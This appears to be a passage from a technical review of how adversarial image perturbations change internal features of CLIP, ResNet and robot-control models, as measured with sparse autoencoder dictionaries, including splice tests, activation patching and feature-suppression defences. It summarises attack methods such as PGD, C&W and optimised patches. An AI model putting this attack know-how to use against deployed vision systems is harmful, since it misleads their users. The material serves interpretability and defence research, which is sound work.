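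The ResNet18 study reports only L0, so its result fits either case. The account based on incidental features predicts something closer to the first case, where many weak features are added. Even F doesn't show how much the added features contribute to the class margin, because a feature's strength doesn't determine its margin weight.

Counts also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one feature, such as "bear", into several narrower ones, so an attack that disturbs "bear" would appear to change several features. The paper that introduced the effective-feature measure tested this by training dictionaries of increasing size on a small network with 64 hidden units. The network performed three simple tasks, which limited how many meaningful features it could have. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or 1.0, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01,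 F kept rising because the autoencoder kept splitting features.

They conclude that absolute counts depend on the dictionary, but that comparisons within one set-up are still valid. For ResNet18, the ratio of 2.8 is therefore more meaningful than the count of 225 extra features. But splitting may be finer among the features that an attack activates than among those active on the clean image, in which case the ratio would overstate how much the network's own features had changed.

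### The comparison in CLIP

The CLIP experiment is in an appendix, which Stevinson and colleagues describe as a preliminary exploration of the approach. The model has twelve layers and classifies about 70% of ImageNet images correctly without training on the classes. The dictionaries come from the Prisma collection and have 49,152 features each.

The comparison uses the 10,000 image pairs described earlier, along with the noisy images. Every attacked image in the set fools CLIP, whereas the ResNet18 counts may include failed attacks. The researchers plotted the number of active features, the overlap and Jaccard similarity with the original image, and the average strength of the active features. They did this at different layers for the CLS token and for the average of the patch tokens, using both activation thresholds (0.1 and 0.001).

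For the patch tokens, they also counted how many distinct features were active anywhere in a set of images. This can show whether attacks on different images activate the same features. If 100 attacked images all gain the same 50 features, the set gains at most 50 distinct features, but if each image gains a different 50, the set could gain 5,000. The measure becomes less useful as the set grows, because almost every feature will be active on some clean image.

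Stevinson and colleagues don't state whether attacks raise or lower any of these measures at any layer, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the increase in ResNet18. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in CLIP, which has a different architecture and hundreds of features already active on an ordinary patch.

The noisy images are still the best part of the design. CLIP classifies 98% of them correctly, so if the noise is as strong as the attack, faint patterns in general cannot explain a change that occurs only in the attacked images.

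This control is limited because noise hardly moves CLIP's image embedding, while an attack of similar size moves it a long way, as Nie and colleagues showed in their filtering experiments. An attack may therefore change more features than noise does simply because it moves the activations further, in whatever direction. To test for this, researchers could add a random vector to the activation itself, with the same length as the change the attack causes in that layer. If the random vector changed as many features as the attack, the number of changed features would reflect only the distance moved.

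### The splice test in CLIP

The table gives the full results of Stevinson and colleagues' splice test, which replaced one layer's activations in CLIP with their reconstructions. Each result is the share of images that CLIP then classified correctly.

| Images | No dictionary | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
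| Noisy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The paper notes a slight "de-attacking" effect and suggests that the dictionaries may filter out some of the adversarial noise. A simpler explanation is random error in the reconstruction, which is enough to explain a recovery of 1% or 2%. The set contains only successful attacks on correctly classified images, so accuracy starts at 1.00 on the original images and 0.00 on the attacked ones, and any disturbance can only lower the first and raise the second. Some attacked images lie just across the boundary between two classes, and even a random error would return a few of them to the correct side.

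At layer 11 both the recovery and the damage are larger, and CLIP now misclassifies 14% of the original images. The dictionary may remove part of the attack there, or it may just be less accurate. Splicing in reconstructions of equally inaccurate but randomly disturbed activations would help distinguish these explanations.

Layer 11 is nevertheless the most informative column. If the numbering starts at zero, as is usual in such software, this is the last of the twelve layers. CLIP computes its answer from the final CLS token alone, so the attack can then affect the answer only through the dictionary. The loss of accuracy on original images shows that the splice included the CLS token, because changing only the patch tokens at that point would have no effect.

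With the reconstruction in place, CLIP still misclassifies 89% of the attacked images. If the dictionary causes errors on attacked images about as often as on original ones, it could account for up to 14 of those percentage points, which leaves roughly three quarters of the attacks intact. Checking whether CLIP gives the same wrong answer with and without the reconstruction would measure this share instead of estimating it.

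The results for layers 2, 5 and 8 look stronger but are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify which tokens the splice replaced. If it replaced only the CLS token, even a poor dictionary could produce these figures, since the patch tokens would still carry both the image and the attack. If it replaced every token, they would show that the dictionaries preserve the image and the attack very well.

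The splice test doesn't show how many features the attack changes, because a large change in one feature can add up to the same vector as small changes in hundreds.

### Counts in networks trained to resist attacks

Researchers can also use dictionaries to compare networks instead of images. If superposition makes a network vulnerable, a network trained to resist attacks should have less of it. The ResNet18 study tested this on networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others against ℓ2 attacks with limits of 1, 3 and 5. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction error whether the TopK dictionaries kept 8, 16 or 32 features active.

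The researchers take the lower error as evidence of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features, so a dictionary of fixed size can represent a smaller share of them. It also tends to have more features active on each image, but the autoencoder can use only k per image. The autoencoder is also more likely to confuse features that are densely packed. The researchers rescaled each network's activations by their own mean and standard deviation so that differences in scale would not affect the comparison. They write that they have no other hypothesis for what could lower the error.

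One network can be easier to reconstruct than another even if both have the same amount of superposition. Suppose two networks each represent 100 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, so neither has any superposition. An image activates 8 features in the first network and 16 features of equal strength in the second. A dictionary that keeps 8 features per image can reconstruct the first network's activations perfectly but loses half of the second's. Rescaling doesn't remove this difference. A robust network might be easier to reconstruct for the same reason, if adversarial training reduces its response to fine detail and so leaves fewer features active on each image. That could make the network harder to attack without changing how much its features overlap.

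*Superposition as Lossy Compression* got the mixed results mentioned earlier by comparing the number of effective features in different networks. In networks trained on small pictures of digits or clothing, adversarial training could double this number with two classes and cut it by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the number in the early layers but raised it sharply in the later ones. The rise was smaller in narrower versions of the network.

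The two studies may not conflict. Classifying a thousand ImageNet classes is hard for a ResNet18, so a loss of features, and the better reconstruction that comes with it, would fit the pattern. But a network that gains features as it becomes more robust counts against the broader claim that robustness requires less superposition. The measure doesn't test that claim directly, because it shows how many features a network uses relative to its neurons, not how much the features' directions overlap.

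The arrangement of those overlaps may matter as well as their amount. In the ResNet18 study's toy networks, adversarial training often made a network more robust than its remaining level of superposition would predict. The study suggests that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension.

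## Features of the target class

A successful targeted attack on CLIP has to move the final CLS token towards the target class. If the attack changes "panda" to "gibbon", it is therefore unsurprising if gibbon features rise or panda features fall there. An untargeted attack need not involve gibbon features at all. If "panda" scores 5 and "gibbon" is second with 4, lowering "panda" to 3 changes the answer to "gibbon" without raising any gibbon features.

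It is still unknown how early in the model the shift begins. It is also unknown whether the attacked panda activates many of the same features as photographs of gibbons, or whether its gibbon score rises through a mechanism that no photograph triggers.

### Comparing attacked images with photographs of the target

A direct test needs ordinary pandas, the same pandas after the attack, and ordinary gibbons. For each dictionary feature j in a layer, researchers can then compute two differences:

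Aⱼ = mean fⱼ(attacked pandas) − mean fⱼ(original pandas)

Nⱼ = mean fⱼ(gibbons) − mean fⱼ(original pandas)

A is the change the attack makes, and N is the natural difference between the classes. If the attack imitates gibbons, A and N point in nearly the same direction and their cosine similarity is close to 1. The ratio (A · N)/(N · N) measures how far the attack moves the image toward the gibbon class, where 1 means it has moved as far as the average gibbon.

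These two numbers can still be misleading. Many small changes hardly affect the cosine similarity, but they add up in the class margin. In the earlier invented example, an attack lowers a panda feature by 1.2, raises a gibbon feature by 0.5, and raises 40 incidental features by 0.1 each. Suppose that, compared with panda photographs, gibbon photographs have a panda feature 2.0 lower, a gibbon feature 2.0 higher, a "branches" feature 1.0 higher, and the same incidental features. The cosine similarity is then 0.78, and the attack has gone 38% of the way, so it looks like a partial imitation of a gibbon, but 30% of the rise in the margin came from the incidental features, which don't distinguish real pandas from real gibbons. Researchers should therefore also multiply each Aⱼ and Nⱼ by the feature's margin weight and compare the contributions.

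The comparison also needs a baseline, because even an unattacked panda image that the model mistakes for a gibbon will not match the average gibbon image. Natural mistakes like this would be a good baseline, since they cross the same class boundary using only patterns found in ordinary photographs.

### Evidence from single neurons

The closest precedent for this comparison is Dong, Su and colleagues' *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), which predates sparse autoencoders for vision models. They attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming each at ten classes to which the networks assigned very low probability. They optimised the attack on three convolutional networks together (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18). For each neuron, they then looked at the 1% of photographs and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most.

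One late neuron in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in photographs. The attacked images that activated it most showed many kinds of objects, and the network misclassified most of them as birds. Attacked pictures of real birds did not activate it. In general, the more specific a neuron's usual meaning, the more the attacked images that activated it most shared a target class, and the less they shared visible content.

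We would expect this if attacks use the target's natural features. Dong and colleagues conclude instead that such neurons never truly detected objects and only respond to patches that help to tell classes apart. Both readings fit the result. Selecting the top 1% also favours striking examples. It shows that some images attacked towards "bird" strongly activate the neuron, but not that most do.

Dong and colleagues' second measurement used whole activation vectors from the last convolutional layer. The average distance from an attacked image to photographs of its target class was 0.80 times the average distance between photographs of the source and target classes in AlexNet, 0.73 times in VGG-16 and 0.76 times in ResNet-18. Attacked images had also moved away from their source class, and were 1.07 to 1.34 times as far from its photographs as those photographs were from one another. They don't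 report the ratio for real photographs of the target class, so it is unclear how much of the distance to that class the attack covered.

Attacked images tended to fit the target class less well than clean images fit the classes they were assigned. Dong and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class's training photographs and measured how unusual each image was for the class the network assigned to it. In a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image would score as more unusual 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18. Unattacked photographs that the network misclassifies might also look unusual, so some of this gap may come from misclassification rather than from the attack itself.

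In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) labelled the units of a ResNet-152 by comparing the regions where each unit was most active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts, textures and colours. When an attack changed the classification of an image from "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp units in the last layers responded less and sofa units responded more. When an attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", airplane units responded less and beach units responded more. In an early layer, a unit for orange responded less to the attacked lamp image, while a unit for blue stayed active on the attacked airliner image, which makes sense because both sky and sea are blue.

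These are two illustrated examples from a late layer, where a shift of this kind is hard to avoid. The labels are also loose, since a unit needed an overlap of just over 4% to count as a detector.

Xu and colleagues' pixel experiments give better evidence that attacks add something for the target instead of only hiding the source. They removed the perturbation from one small square of the image at a time and recorded how far the source score recovered and the target score fell. In an attack from "badger" to "computer", the perturbation in most squares mainly raised the target score. When they confined another attack, from "flatworm" to "knot", to the region that identified the flatworm, it needed a maximum distortion per square of 1.2 instead of 0.25. The attack apparently needed other parts of the image to build up evidence for the target. These experiments don't show whether that evidence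 resembled the evidence in a photograph of a knot.

### Attacks on five convolutional networks

The fullest study of what attacks do to internal features is *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024). They used five networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50) and 50 photographs from each of eight classes: four kinds of road vehicle, horse, zebra, orange and banana. They attacked each photograph towards each of the other seven classes, using PGD, its close relative BIM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. This gave 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. They also tested a visible patch, which falls outside the definition of an adversarial example used here.

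The cosine similarity between the activations of each original image and its attacked version fell slowly in the early layers and then faster and faster. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it fell to almost 0.2 under PGD and BIM, so the activations had little in common with the original ones. C&W generally caused a smaller drop.

Mikriukov and colleagues did not compare attacked images with photographs of the target class, so the similarity of 0.2 doesn't show whether the attack produced activations typical of that class. If photographs of a garbage truck and a banana also have a similarity of about 0.2 in that layer, the attack could have changed the activations of one into those of the other. If they have a similarity of 0.5, the attack produced activations typical of neither class.

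Next, they split the activations into components with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The activations form a matrix A with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel of the network. NMF finds an approximation

A ≈ W M

in which neither W nor M has any negative entries. Each row of M is a component, and W records how strongly it is present at each position. A component resembles a dictionary feature, but this analysis used only a handful, fitted to the images under study, where a sparse autoencoder has thousands that stay fixed.

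One experiment on ResNet18 compared images of fire trucks with the same images after a BIM attack towards the class "taxi". A component for the windshield remained after the attack but highlighted different areas. A component for the bottom of the cab fell from first to third place in importance. One component of the attacked images had no counterpart in the originals and was not recognisable as part of a taxi or anything else.

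Across all the networks, stronger attacks replaced more components, and C&W replaced the fewest. Some of this replacement may come from the method, because Mikriukov and colleagues factorised the original and attacked images separately and paired the components whose highlighted regions overlapped most. Separate factorisations of two sets of unattacked fire truck images would not match perfectly either. Using one fixed dictionary for both original and attacked images avoids this problem.

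### Which parts of the perturbation matter

The most relevant experiments split up the perturbation in a late layer, Δz, which is the attacked image's activation minus the original's. Mikriukov and colleagues first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the variation each explains. They conclude that a small number of directions holds most of the perturbation, but their figures are less clear-cut. For PGD on ResNet18, about 60 of 512 directions explain half the variation, but it takes about 300 to explain 90%. For ResNet50, which has 2,048 directions in that layer, it takes about 55 and 485. It is hard to call this few or many without the same figures for random noise or ordinary photographs. PCA as they describe it also subtracts the average first, so it would miss a shift that all attacked images share, which is the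 kind a common target class should produce.

They then used NMF to find three components of the perturbation. NMF can't handle negative numbers, so they first set every decrease in activation to zero. This discards most of what an attack does to suppress the source class and biases the search towards what the attack adds.

To test a component m, scaled to length one, they added only that part of the perturbation to the original activation z(x) and ran the rest of the network:

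z(x) + γ (Δz · m) m

At γ = 0 the network receives the original activation, and at γ = 1 it receives that activation plus all of the component. They compared the result with adding the whole perturbation scaled by the same γ, γΔz.

In attacks from "pickup" to "banana", at least one of the three components, and typically the two most prominent, raised the network's confidence in "banana" and lowered its confidence in "pickup". Their effect grew more slowly than that of the whole perturbation. The remaining component usually strengthened "pickup", perhaps because the decreases that would have balanced it were discarded. Results were similar for other class pairs and networks. Components found with PCA had the same effect, but it was weaker.

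A single direction in a late layer can therefore produce part of the attack's effect. But the attack chose the perturbation to raise "banana", so we would expect at least one of its main components to do so. A more informative test would compare the attack's component with a step of the same length from the average pickup photograph towards the average banana photograph. If the component raised "banana" much more than that step did, the attack would be using something beyond the natural difference between the classes.

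### Why a shared direction need not be a natural feature

The components also resembled one another across attacks. For ResNet50, Mikriukov and colleagues collected all 63 components of the perturbations aimed at "taxi", three for each of the 21 combinations of attack and source class. The three attacks started from seven source classes, which included vehicles, animals and fruit. They found two large clusters of about 20 similar components each, so most combinations may contribute one component to each cluster. For other targets and networks, they found at least one large cluster. They conclude that attacks use directions specific to the target class and largely independent of the source.

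There is good evidence that the perturbations' direction does not depend on the source, but weaker evidence that it is specific to the target, because the clusters come from comparing only perturbations that share a target. A direction common to all attacks, regardless of target, would produce the same kind of cluster.

Krakover and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on other classifiers moved CLIP's embeddings in a consistent direction that is not tied to any target class. The centres of the clean and attacked groups moved further apart as the perturbation limit rose. An image's distance from the expected end of this shift was enough to rank a PGD image as more suspicious than a clean one 89% of the time, but only 66% of the time for C&W.

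Even a direction specific to "taxi" isn't necessarily a feature of taxis. The ResNet50 layer in this experiment is the last one before the network averages over positions and applies its linear classifier. To raise the score for "taxi" above the score for source class s, an attack must move the average activation along w_taxi − w_s, where each w is a class's weight vector. If all the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the directions for any two source classes have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain w_taxi. If each class also used its own channels, setting the decreases to zero would leave only w_taxi and raise the similarity to 1. The classifier alone could therefore produce such a cluster.

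The target class's weight vector may itself include directions along which photographs hardly vary. Suppose that photographs of gibbons and pandas differ along only one direction in the last layer. The gibbon weight vector minus the panda one has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along this direction and 0.8 along a second direction at right angles to it. Photographs hardly vary along the second direction, so training on them does little to remove that component. A step of length 1 towards real gibbons raises gibbon's margin over panda by 0.6, while a step of length 1 along the weight difference raises it by 1. The second step is the more efficient attack, but 64% of its squared length is in a direction that doesn't distinguish gibbons from pandas in photographs. If that component comes from the gibbon weight vector, attacks aimed at "gibbon" will use it whatever the source class.

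### Shapes and colours inside CLIP

A preliminary experiment from 2024 looked for natural features of the target class in classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. The researchers labelled photographs of fruit and vegetables from 36 classes with simple concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid". For each concept and each layer, they trained a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. They then attacked images with an iterated version of FGSM and tracked how the probes' outputs changed at each step.

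The aim was to test whether an attack activates meaningful features or exploits high-frequency directions that the model has overfitted. In the first case, a lemon that the model mistakes for a tomato should gain a tomato's shape. In the second, concepts like shape need not change.

Attacking a lemon towards "tomato" gradually switched off the "ovaloid" probe in layer 11 and switched on the "sphere" probe. The "sphere" probe did not change in layers 0 and 6. Attacking a tomato towards "lemon" made "sphere" disappear in layer 11. Attacking a lemon towards "banana" left "yellow" the same in every layer shown, as it should if the attack moves towards a real banana.

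The results favour the first hypothesis in the last layer only. The attack's effect has to pass through the middle layers to reach the last one, so if the shape is unchanged at layer 6, the effect must take some other form there. That would fit an account in which many incidental changes become target features late in the model.

The probes are too uncertain to settle this. Shape correlates with class in a small set of fruit, so a "sphere" probe in the last layer may partly detect "tomato or orange", which any successful attack would have to change. The researchers raise this kind of doubt. The "sphere" probe also seemed to work better in later layers, so an early probe may have missed a real change in shape. The unchanged "yellow" is weak evidence because an attack that had no effect on colour would give the same result. An attack from lemon to tomato would test colour better, since "yellow"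 should fade and "red" should appear, but the researchers reported only shapes for that pair.

### Attacks aimed at a text or at an image

CLIP gives the attacker a choice that an ordinary classifier doesn't, since the target can be either a sentence or another picture. A text-directed attack raises the similarity between the image embedding e and the text embedding of the target class:

maximise e(x + δ) · u_target

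An image-directed attack chooses a guide image x_g, such as a photograph of a gibbon, and brings the two image embeddings together:

minimise ‖e(x + δ) − e(x_g)‖²

For embeddings of length one, the image-directed objective is the same as maximising e(x + δ) · e(x_g), so its formula is nearly identical to that of the text-directed objective. The guide image x_g itself reaches the optimum of the image-directed objective, but probably no photograph reaches the optimum of the text-directed one, because image and text embeddings form two separate clusters, as *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) illustrates.

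The objective of a text-directed attack also leaves most of the image embedding unconstrained. If the attack reaches a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the text embedding, 91% of the image embedding's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the text embedding. For an image-directed attack that reaches 0.9 with its guide, the corresponding share is only 19%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared the two kinds of attack. The researchers chose random sentences as targets, generated a picture of each with a text-to-image model, and used CLIP to score how well images matched the sentences. Images from the image-directed attack scored about the same as the generated pictures. Images from the text-directed attack scored higher, even though the generated pictures really showed the target.

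The two attacks should affect dictionary features differently. A text-directed attack on a panda should raise the features that best match the word "gibbon", possibly beyond their level in any gibbon photograph, along with any incidental features that overlap with the text direction. Its objective doesn't require raising the features for a gibbon's usual surroundings. Photographs of gibbons tend to include branches and leaves, and dictionaries for CLIP have features for surroundings of this kind. Joseph and colleagues, for example, found some for land and water backgrounds. If the gibbon features rose without any features for the usual surroundings, the attack would be producing a combination that is rare in photographs.

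A successful image-directed attack should also reproduce features for the guide image's background and colours at the final CLS token. Finding them there would reveal little, because their presence follows almost directly from the objective. The earlier layers and the patch tokens are more informative, because the objective constrains them only through their effect on the embedding. The attacked panda image could closely match the gibbon photograph at the final CLS token and still have little in common with it in the middle layers.

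An attacker can also target an earlier layer. Sabour and colleagues introduced an attack that alters an image so that its activations at a chosen layer k match those of a guide image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the objective as minimising ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x_g)‖², where φₖ is the activation in layer k, x′ is the attacked image and x_g is the guide image, without changing any pixel value by more than a set limit. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), when Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the matched activations, the results resembled the guide image. Vision transformers have the same weakness. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), a study of medical images, found that very different images can have very similar representations, and that imperceptibly different images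 can have very different ones.

A faint perturbation can therefore activate many of the features that a natural target image activates, if the attacker optimizes for this. An ordinary attack optimizes only for a wrong label, and the easiest way to get one may be quite different.

### The measurement nobody has made

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that labels CLIP's dictionary features by class and tracks them through an attack. A few studies come close, including the unlabelled counts by Stevinson and colleagues. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how an attack shifts concepts that the user names in words. They use a separate vision-language model, so their results show how that model responds to the image, not what happened inside the attacked model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026)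 compares dictionary activations before and after an image is changed, but the reported comparison uses blurring rather than optimised perturbations.

The method in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* could miss target features even when they are strong, because it ranks features by their average rise over all attacked images. At least one of the paper's attacks, M-Attack, optimises random crops of each image towards a target image. If the targets differ between images, a feature for one target, such as a gibbon, rises in only a few images, so its average rise is small. The ranking then favours features that rise whatever the target.

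Researchers could run the missing experiment largely with the public dictionaries and ImageNet, which has hundreds of labelled photographs of every class. They could measure how selective each feature is for each class on ordinary photographs, then follow the features through the attack, layer by layer. Few pairs of source and target class would occur often, because there are nearly a million possible pairs and only 10,000 attacked images. Researchers would therefore have to compare each attacked image with photographs of its own target class and then average the results.

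An analysis should also look beyond the source and target classes. In one of the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, an attack that turned a truck into a "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps between the class directions. A "ship" feature that rose in such an attack would count as incidental, but its rise would be predictable. A feature labelled with a class also doesn't necessarily influence the answer. For example, a feature common in gibbon photographs may have a margin weight close to zero.

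The middle layers would be the place to check whether an attack works through the target's features. If attacked pandas had the same gibbon features there as pandas that CLIP mistakes for gibbons without an attack, the attack would probably be using natural evidence for the target. If those features rose only in the last layer or two, after many changes unlike those in any photograph, they would look more like a result of the attack than its means. Even a close match in the middle layers could still be a sum of unrelated overlaps that the dictionary describes as one feature. It also would not show that the gibbon features cause the error, which can only be tested by removing them.

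## Removing features to find which ones cause the error

A feature can respond to an attack without causing the model's mistake. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found this in InternVL3.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They selected nine attention heads (parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that seemed to respond to writing. About two of the nine were more active than usual for each image, but switching them off hardly changed how well the model handled misleading words in a picture. Similarly, a gibbon feature that rises in an attacked panda image might not cause the error. To find out, researchers have to undo the rise and see whether the answer changes.

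### Restoring and adding

Take a group G of dictionary features in one layer. Researchers can restore the group to its clean values on the attacked image:

z(attacked) − Σ Δfⱼ dⱼ, summed over the features in G

They can also add the same changes to the original image:

z(original) + Σ Δfⱼ dⱼ, summed over the features in G

In both cases, the rest of the model then runs on the edited activation. If restoring the group brings back the right answer, the error depended on those changes. If adding the changes to the original image's activation produces the error, they were enough to cause it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide for work on language models, calls the first test denoising and the second noising.

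The groups here would be source, target, incidental and texture features, sorted beforehand using ordinary photographs. The table shows both edits applied to the invented example from the margin decomposition, in which the attack raises the margin from −3.0 to +1.0. A positive margin means the model answers "gibbon".

| Group | Margin after restoring it on the attacked image | Margin after adding it to the original image |
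|---|---|---|
| Source feature | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Target feature | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 40 incidental features | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| All features together | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Restoring either the source feature or the incidental features corrects the answer, but neither group can produce the error alone. A researcher who restored only one group and ran no other experiment might call that group the cause.

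The example is linear, so each group moves the margin by the same amount in both experiments. In a real network, the amounts can differ. Suppose a later layer responds when either of two features is active. Restoring only one leaves the error in place because the other is still active, but adding only one to the original image produces the error. If the later layer responds only when both features are active, restoring either one removes the error, and adding only one doesn't produce it.

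As in the splice test, the edit has to cover every token whose features changed. The middle layers are again more informative than the final CLS token.

An edited activation may also be one that no image would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a value from a clean run may not fit the corrupted run it is placed in, and that a behaviour may depend on several redundant circuits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input make a model behave abnormally, which could make conclusions unreliable. Adding a gibbon feature to a panda image's activations without the hundreds of other changes that came with it carries the same risk.

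Restoring a feature shows how it affects the model's answer, but not what activated it. To find that out, researchers would have to restore parts of the image. In a similar test on ordinary photographs, Han and colleagues inserted the patches that their method identified as causes of a CLIP feature. This controlled the feature better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

### The reconstruction error and the random groups

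Restoring every feature gives the original activation plus Δr, the change in the reconstruction error. Δr can matter because dictionaries are incomplete. The TopK dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP's residual stream explain between 68% and 83% of the variance, so much of an attack's effect could lie in the part they leave unexplained. If the model still answers "gibbon" after researchers restore all the features, the dictionary doesn't capture the part of the attack that causes the error.

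The error term can also make the features seem to explain more than they do. In the earlier example of an overreacting encoder, the margin rose by 1.0, with 3.0 from the features and −2.0 from the error term. Restoring the features would lower the margin by 3.0, to 2.0 below its value on the original image, so they would seem to explain the whole change. Restoring only the error term in a separate arm of the experiment would reveal the problem, because the margin would rise by 2.0.

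The main control is to restore a random group of features of the same size. Restoring almost any of the features that an attack changed brings the activation closer to the original, which may be enough to correct the classification of images near a class boundary. The source or target features are therefore interesting only if restoring them corrects more errors than restoring a random group.

The random group should come from features that the attack changed. With about 500 active features in a dictionary of 49,152, a random draw of 40 would contain less than one active feature on average, so restoring the group would usually do nothing. This may have made one published control too easy to beat. Joseph and colleagues switched off features for blond hair so that CLIP would rely less on hair colour when classifying celebrities as male or female. Accuracy on the group CLIP classified least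 accurately rose from 77.8% to as much as 81.1%. Switching off random features left it at 77.8% in every layer, as we would expect if most of them were inactive. The random group should also match the real one in the total length of its change, since one feature that moved by 1.2 shifts the activation about twice as far as 40 unrelated features that moved by 0.1 each.

Comparing the selected features with one random set isn't enough, because the effects of random sets can vary widely. Liu and colleagues tested five CLIP models on pictures with misleading words. In each model, they suppressed the attention heads that their method had linked to written text, and then twenty random sets of the same size. In one model, the random sets raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average and by 16.5 at best. In another, their effects ranged from a loss of 35.9 points to a gain of 11.8. Suppressing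 the selected heads gave higher accuracy than the best random set in every model, but by only 0.2 points in the largest.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with all these groups and controls on imperceptible attacks against CLIP. In their component test, Mikriukov and colleagues added parts of a perturbation to clean activations in convolutional networks, but they did not use a fixed dictionary. The closest experiments with dictionary features use visible attacks.

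### One feature for a visible patch

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They attacked each model with a patch, a small, conspicuous square of pixels optimised to make the robot move incorrectly, and used the same patch for every task.

They trained TopK dictionaries on activations averaged over the input tokens, using only runs without a patch. They then switched the patch on and off during ten further runs and found several features that followed it. From these, they chose the feature whose activation correlated with the patch's presence above 0.6 in the most runs.

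To suppress the feature, they subtracted a fraction λ of its contribution from every token:

z − λ fⱼ dⱼ

A linear probe determined when to remove the features. The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed. Each setting with no patch or an intermittent patch had 500 runs. The intermittent patch appeared for ten frames at a time.

| Model and patch | No defence | Suppression when the probe detects a patch | Constant suppression |
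|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| π0.5, 3 appearances | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, 10 appearances | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| π0.5, always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| SmolVLA, 3 appearances | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA, 10 appearances | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| SmolVLA, always visible | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The best result is the rise from 26.0% to 32.4%, which recovers less than a quarter of the drop the patch caused. It is also the only gain from detected suppression clearly larger than the two or three points that chance could produce with 500 runs. When the patch was always visible, suppression didn't help. The feature therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the patch's effect.

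The feature also helps on clean images, where suppressing it constantly lowered success from 54.4% to 35.2%. This may explain why weak suppression worked best, with λ between 0.2 and 0.3. If the feature is normally at 1.0 and the patch raises it to 1.3, reducing it by a quarter brings it to about 0.98, close to normal. The same reduction on a clean image leaves it at 0.75, which is too low. Restoring the clean value would be a more precise test, and this is possible in a simulator, which can render the same scene with and without the patch.

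Horiba and colleagues compared their chosen feature with random features from the deeper layers. Removing some of these also raised success, but by less, and removing others lowered it. The chosen feature is therefore a better target than most, but it is not the only one responsible for the error.

A patch might produce one clear feature where a faint perturbation does not, because the attacker can change the patch's pixels as much as they like and so cause large changes along a few directions. An attack with a small ε has to combine many small changes, like the 400 in the earlier arithmetic. The dictionary for π0.5 keeps only 12 features active, which is too few to represent them all.

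The patch is also the same pattern every time, so a feature can respond to it consistently. PGD's perturbations vary between images and even between starting points. But Horiba and colleagues did not test faint perturbations, so this contrast is an inference from how the two attacks work.

They also tried an unoptimised patch, a plain picture of a robot gripper. With ten appearances, it cut π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and detected suppression raised the rate to 33.6%. The defence worked far better against this picture of a familiar object than against an optimised pattern, perhaps because the model already has distinct features for such objects.

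### Suppressing the features for written words

Typographic attacks, in which a written word misleads CLIP, exploit the model's ability to read, which it learned in training because the text in a picture often matches its caption.

Joseph and colleagues wrote wrong labels on ImageNet photographs and selected the last-layer features whose average activation rose by more than 1. They added features with similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152, and set them all to zero. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 66% to 72% on one benchmark, from 63% to 67% on a second and from 54% to 79% on a third. The second benchmark has only 110 images, so the gain there is about four images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. For this task, they did not report what happens when random features are removed instead.

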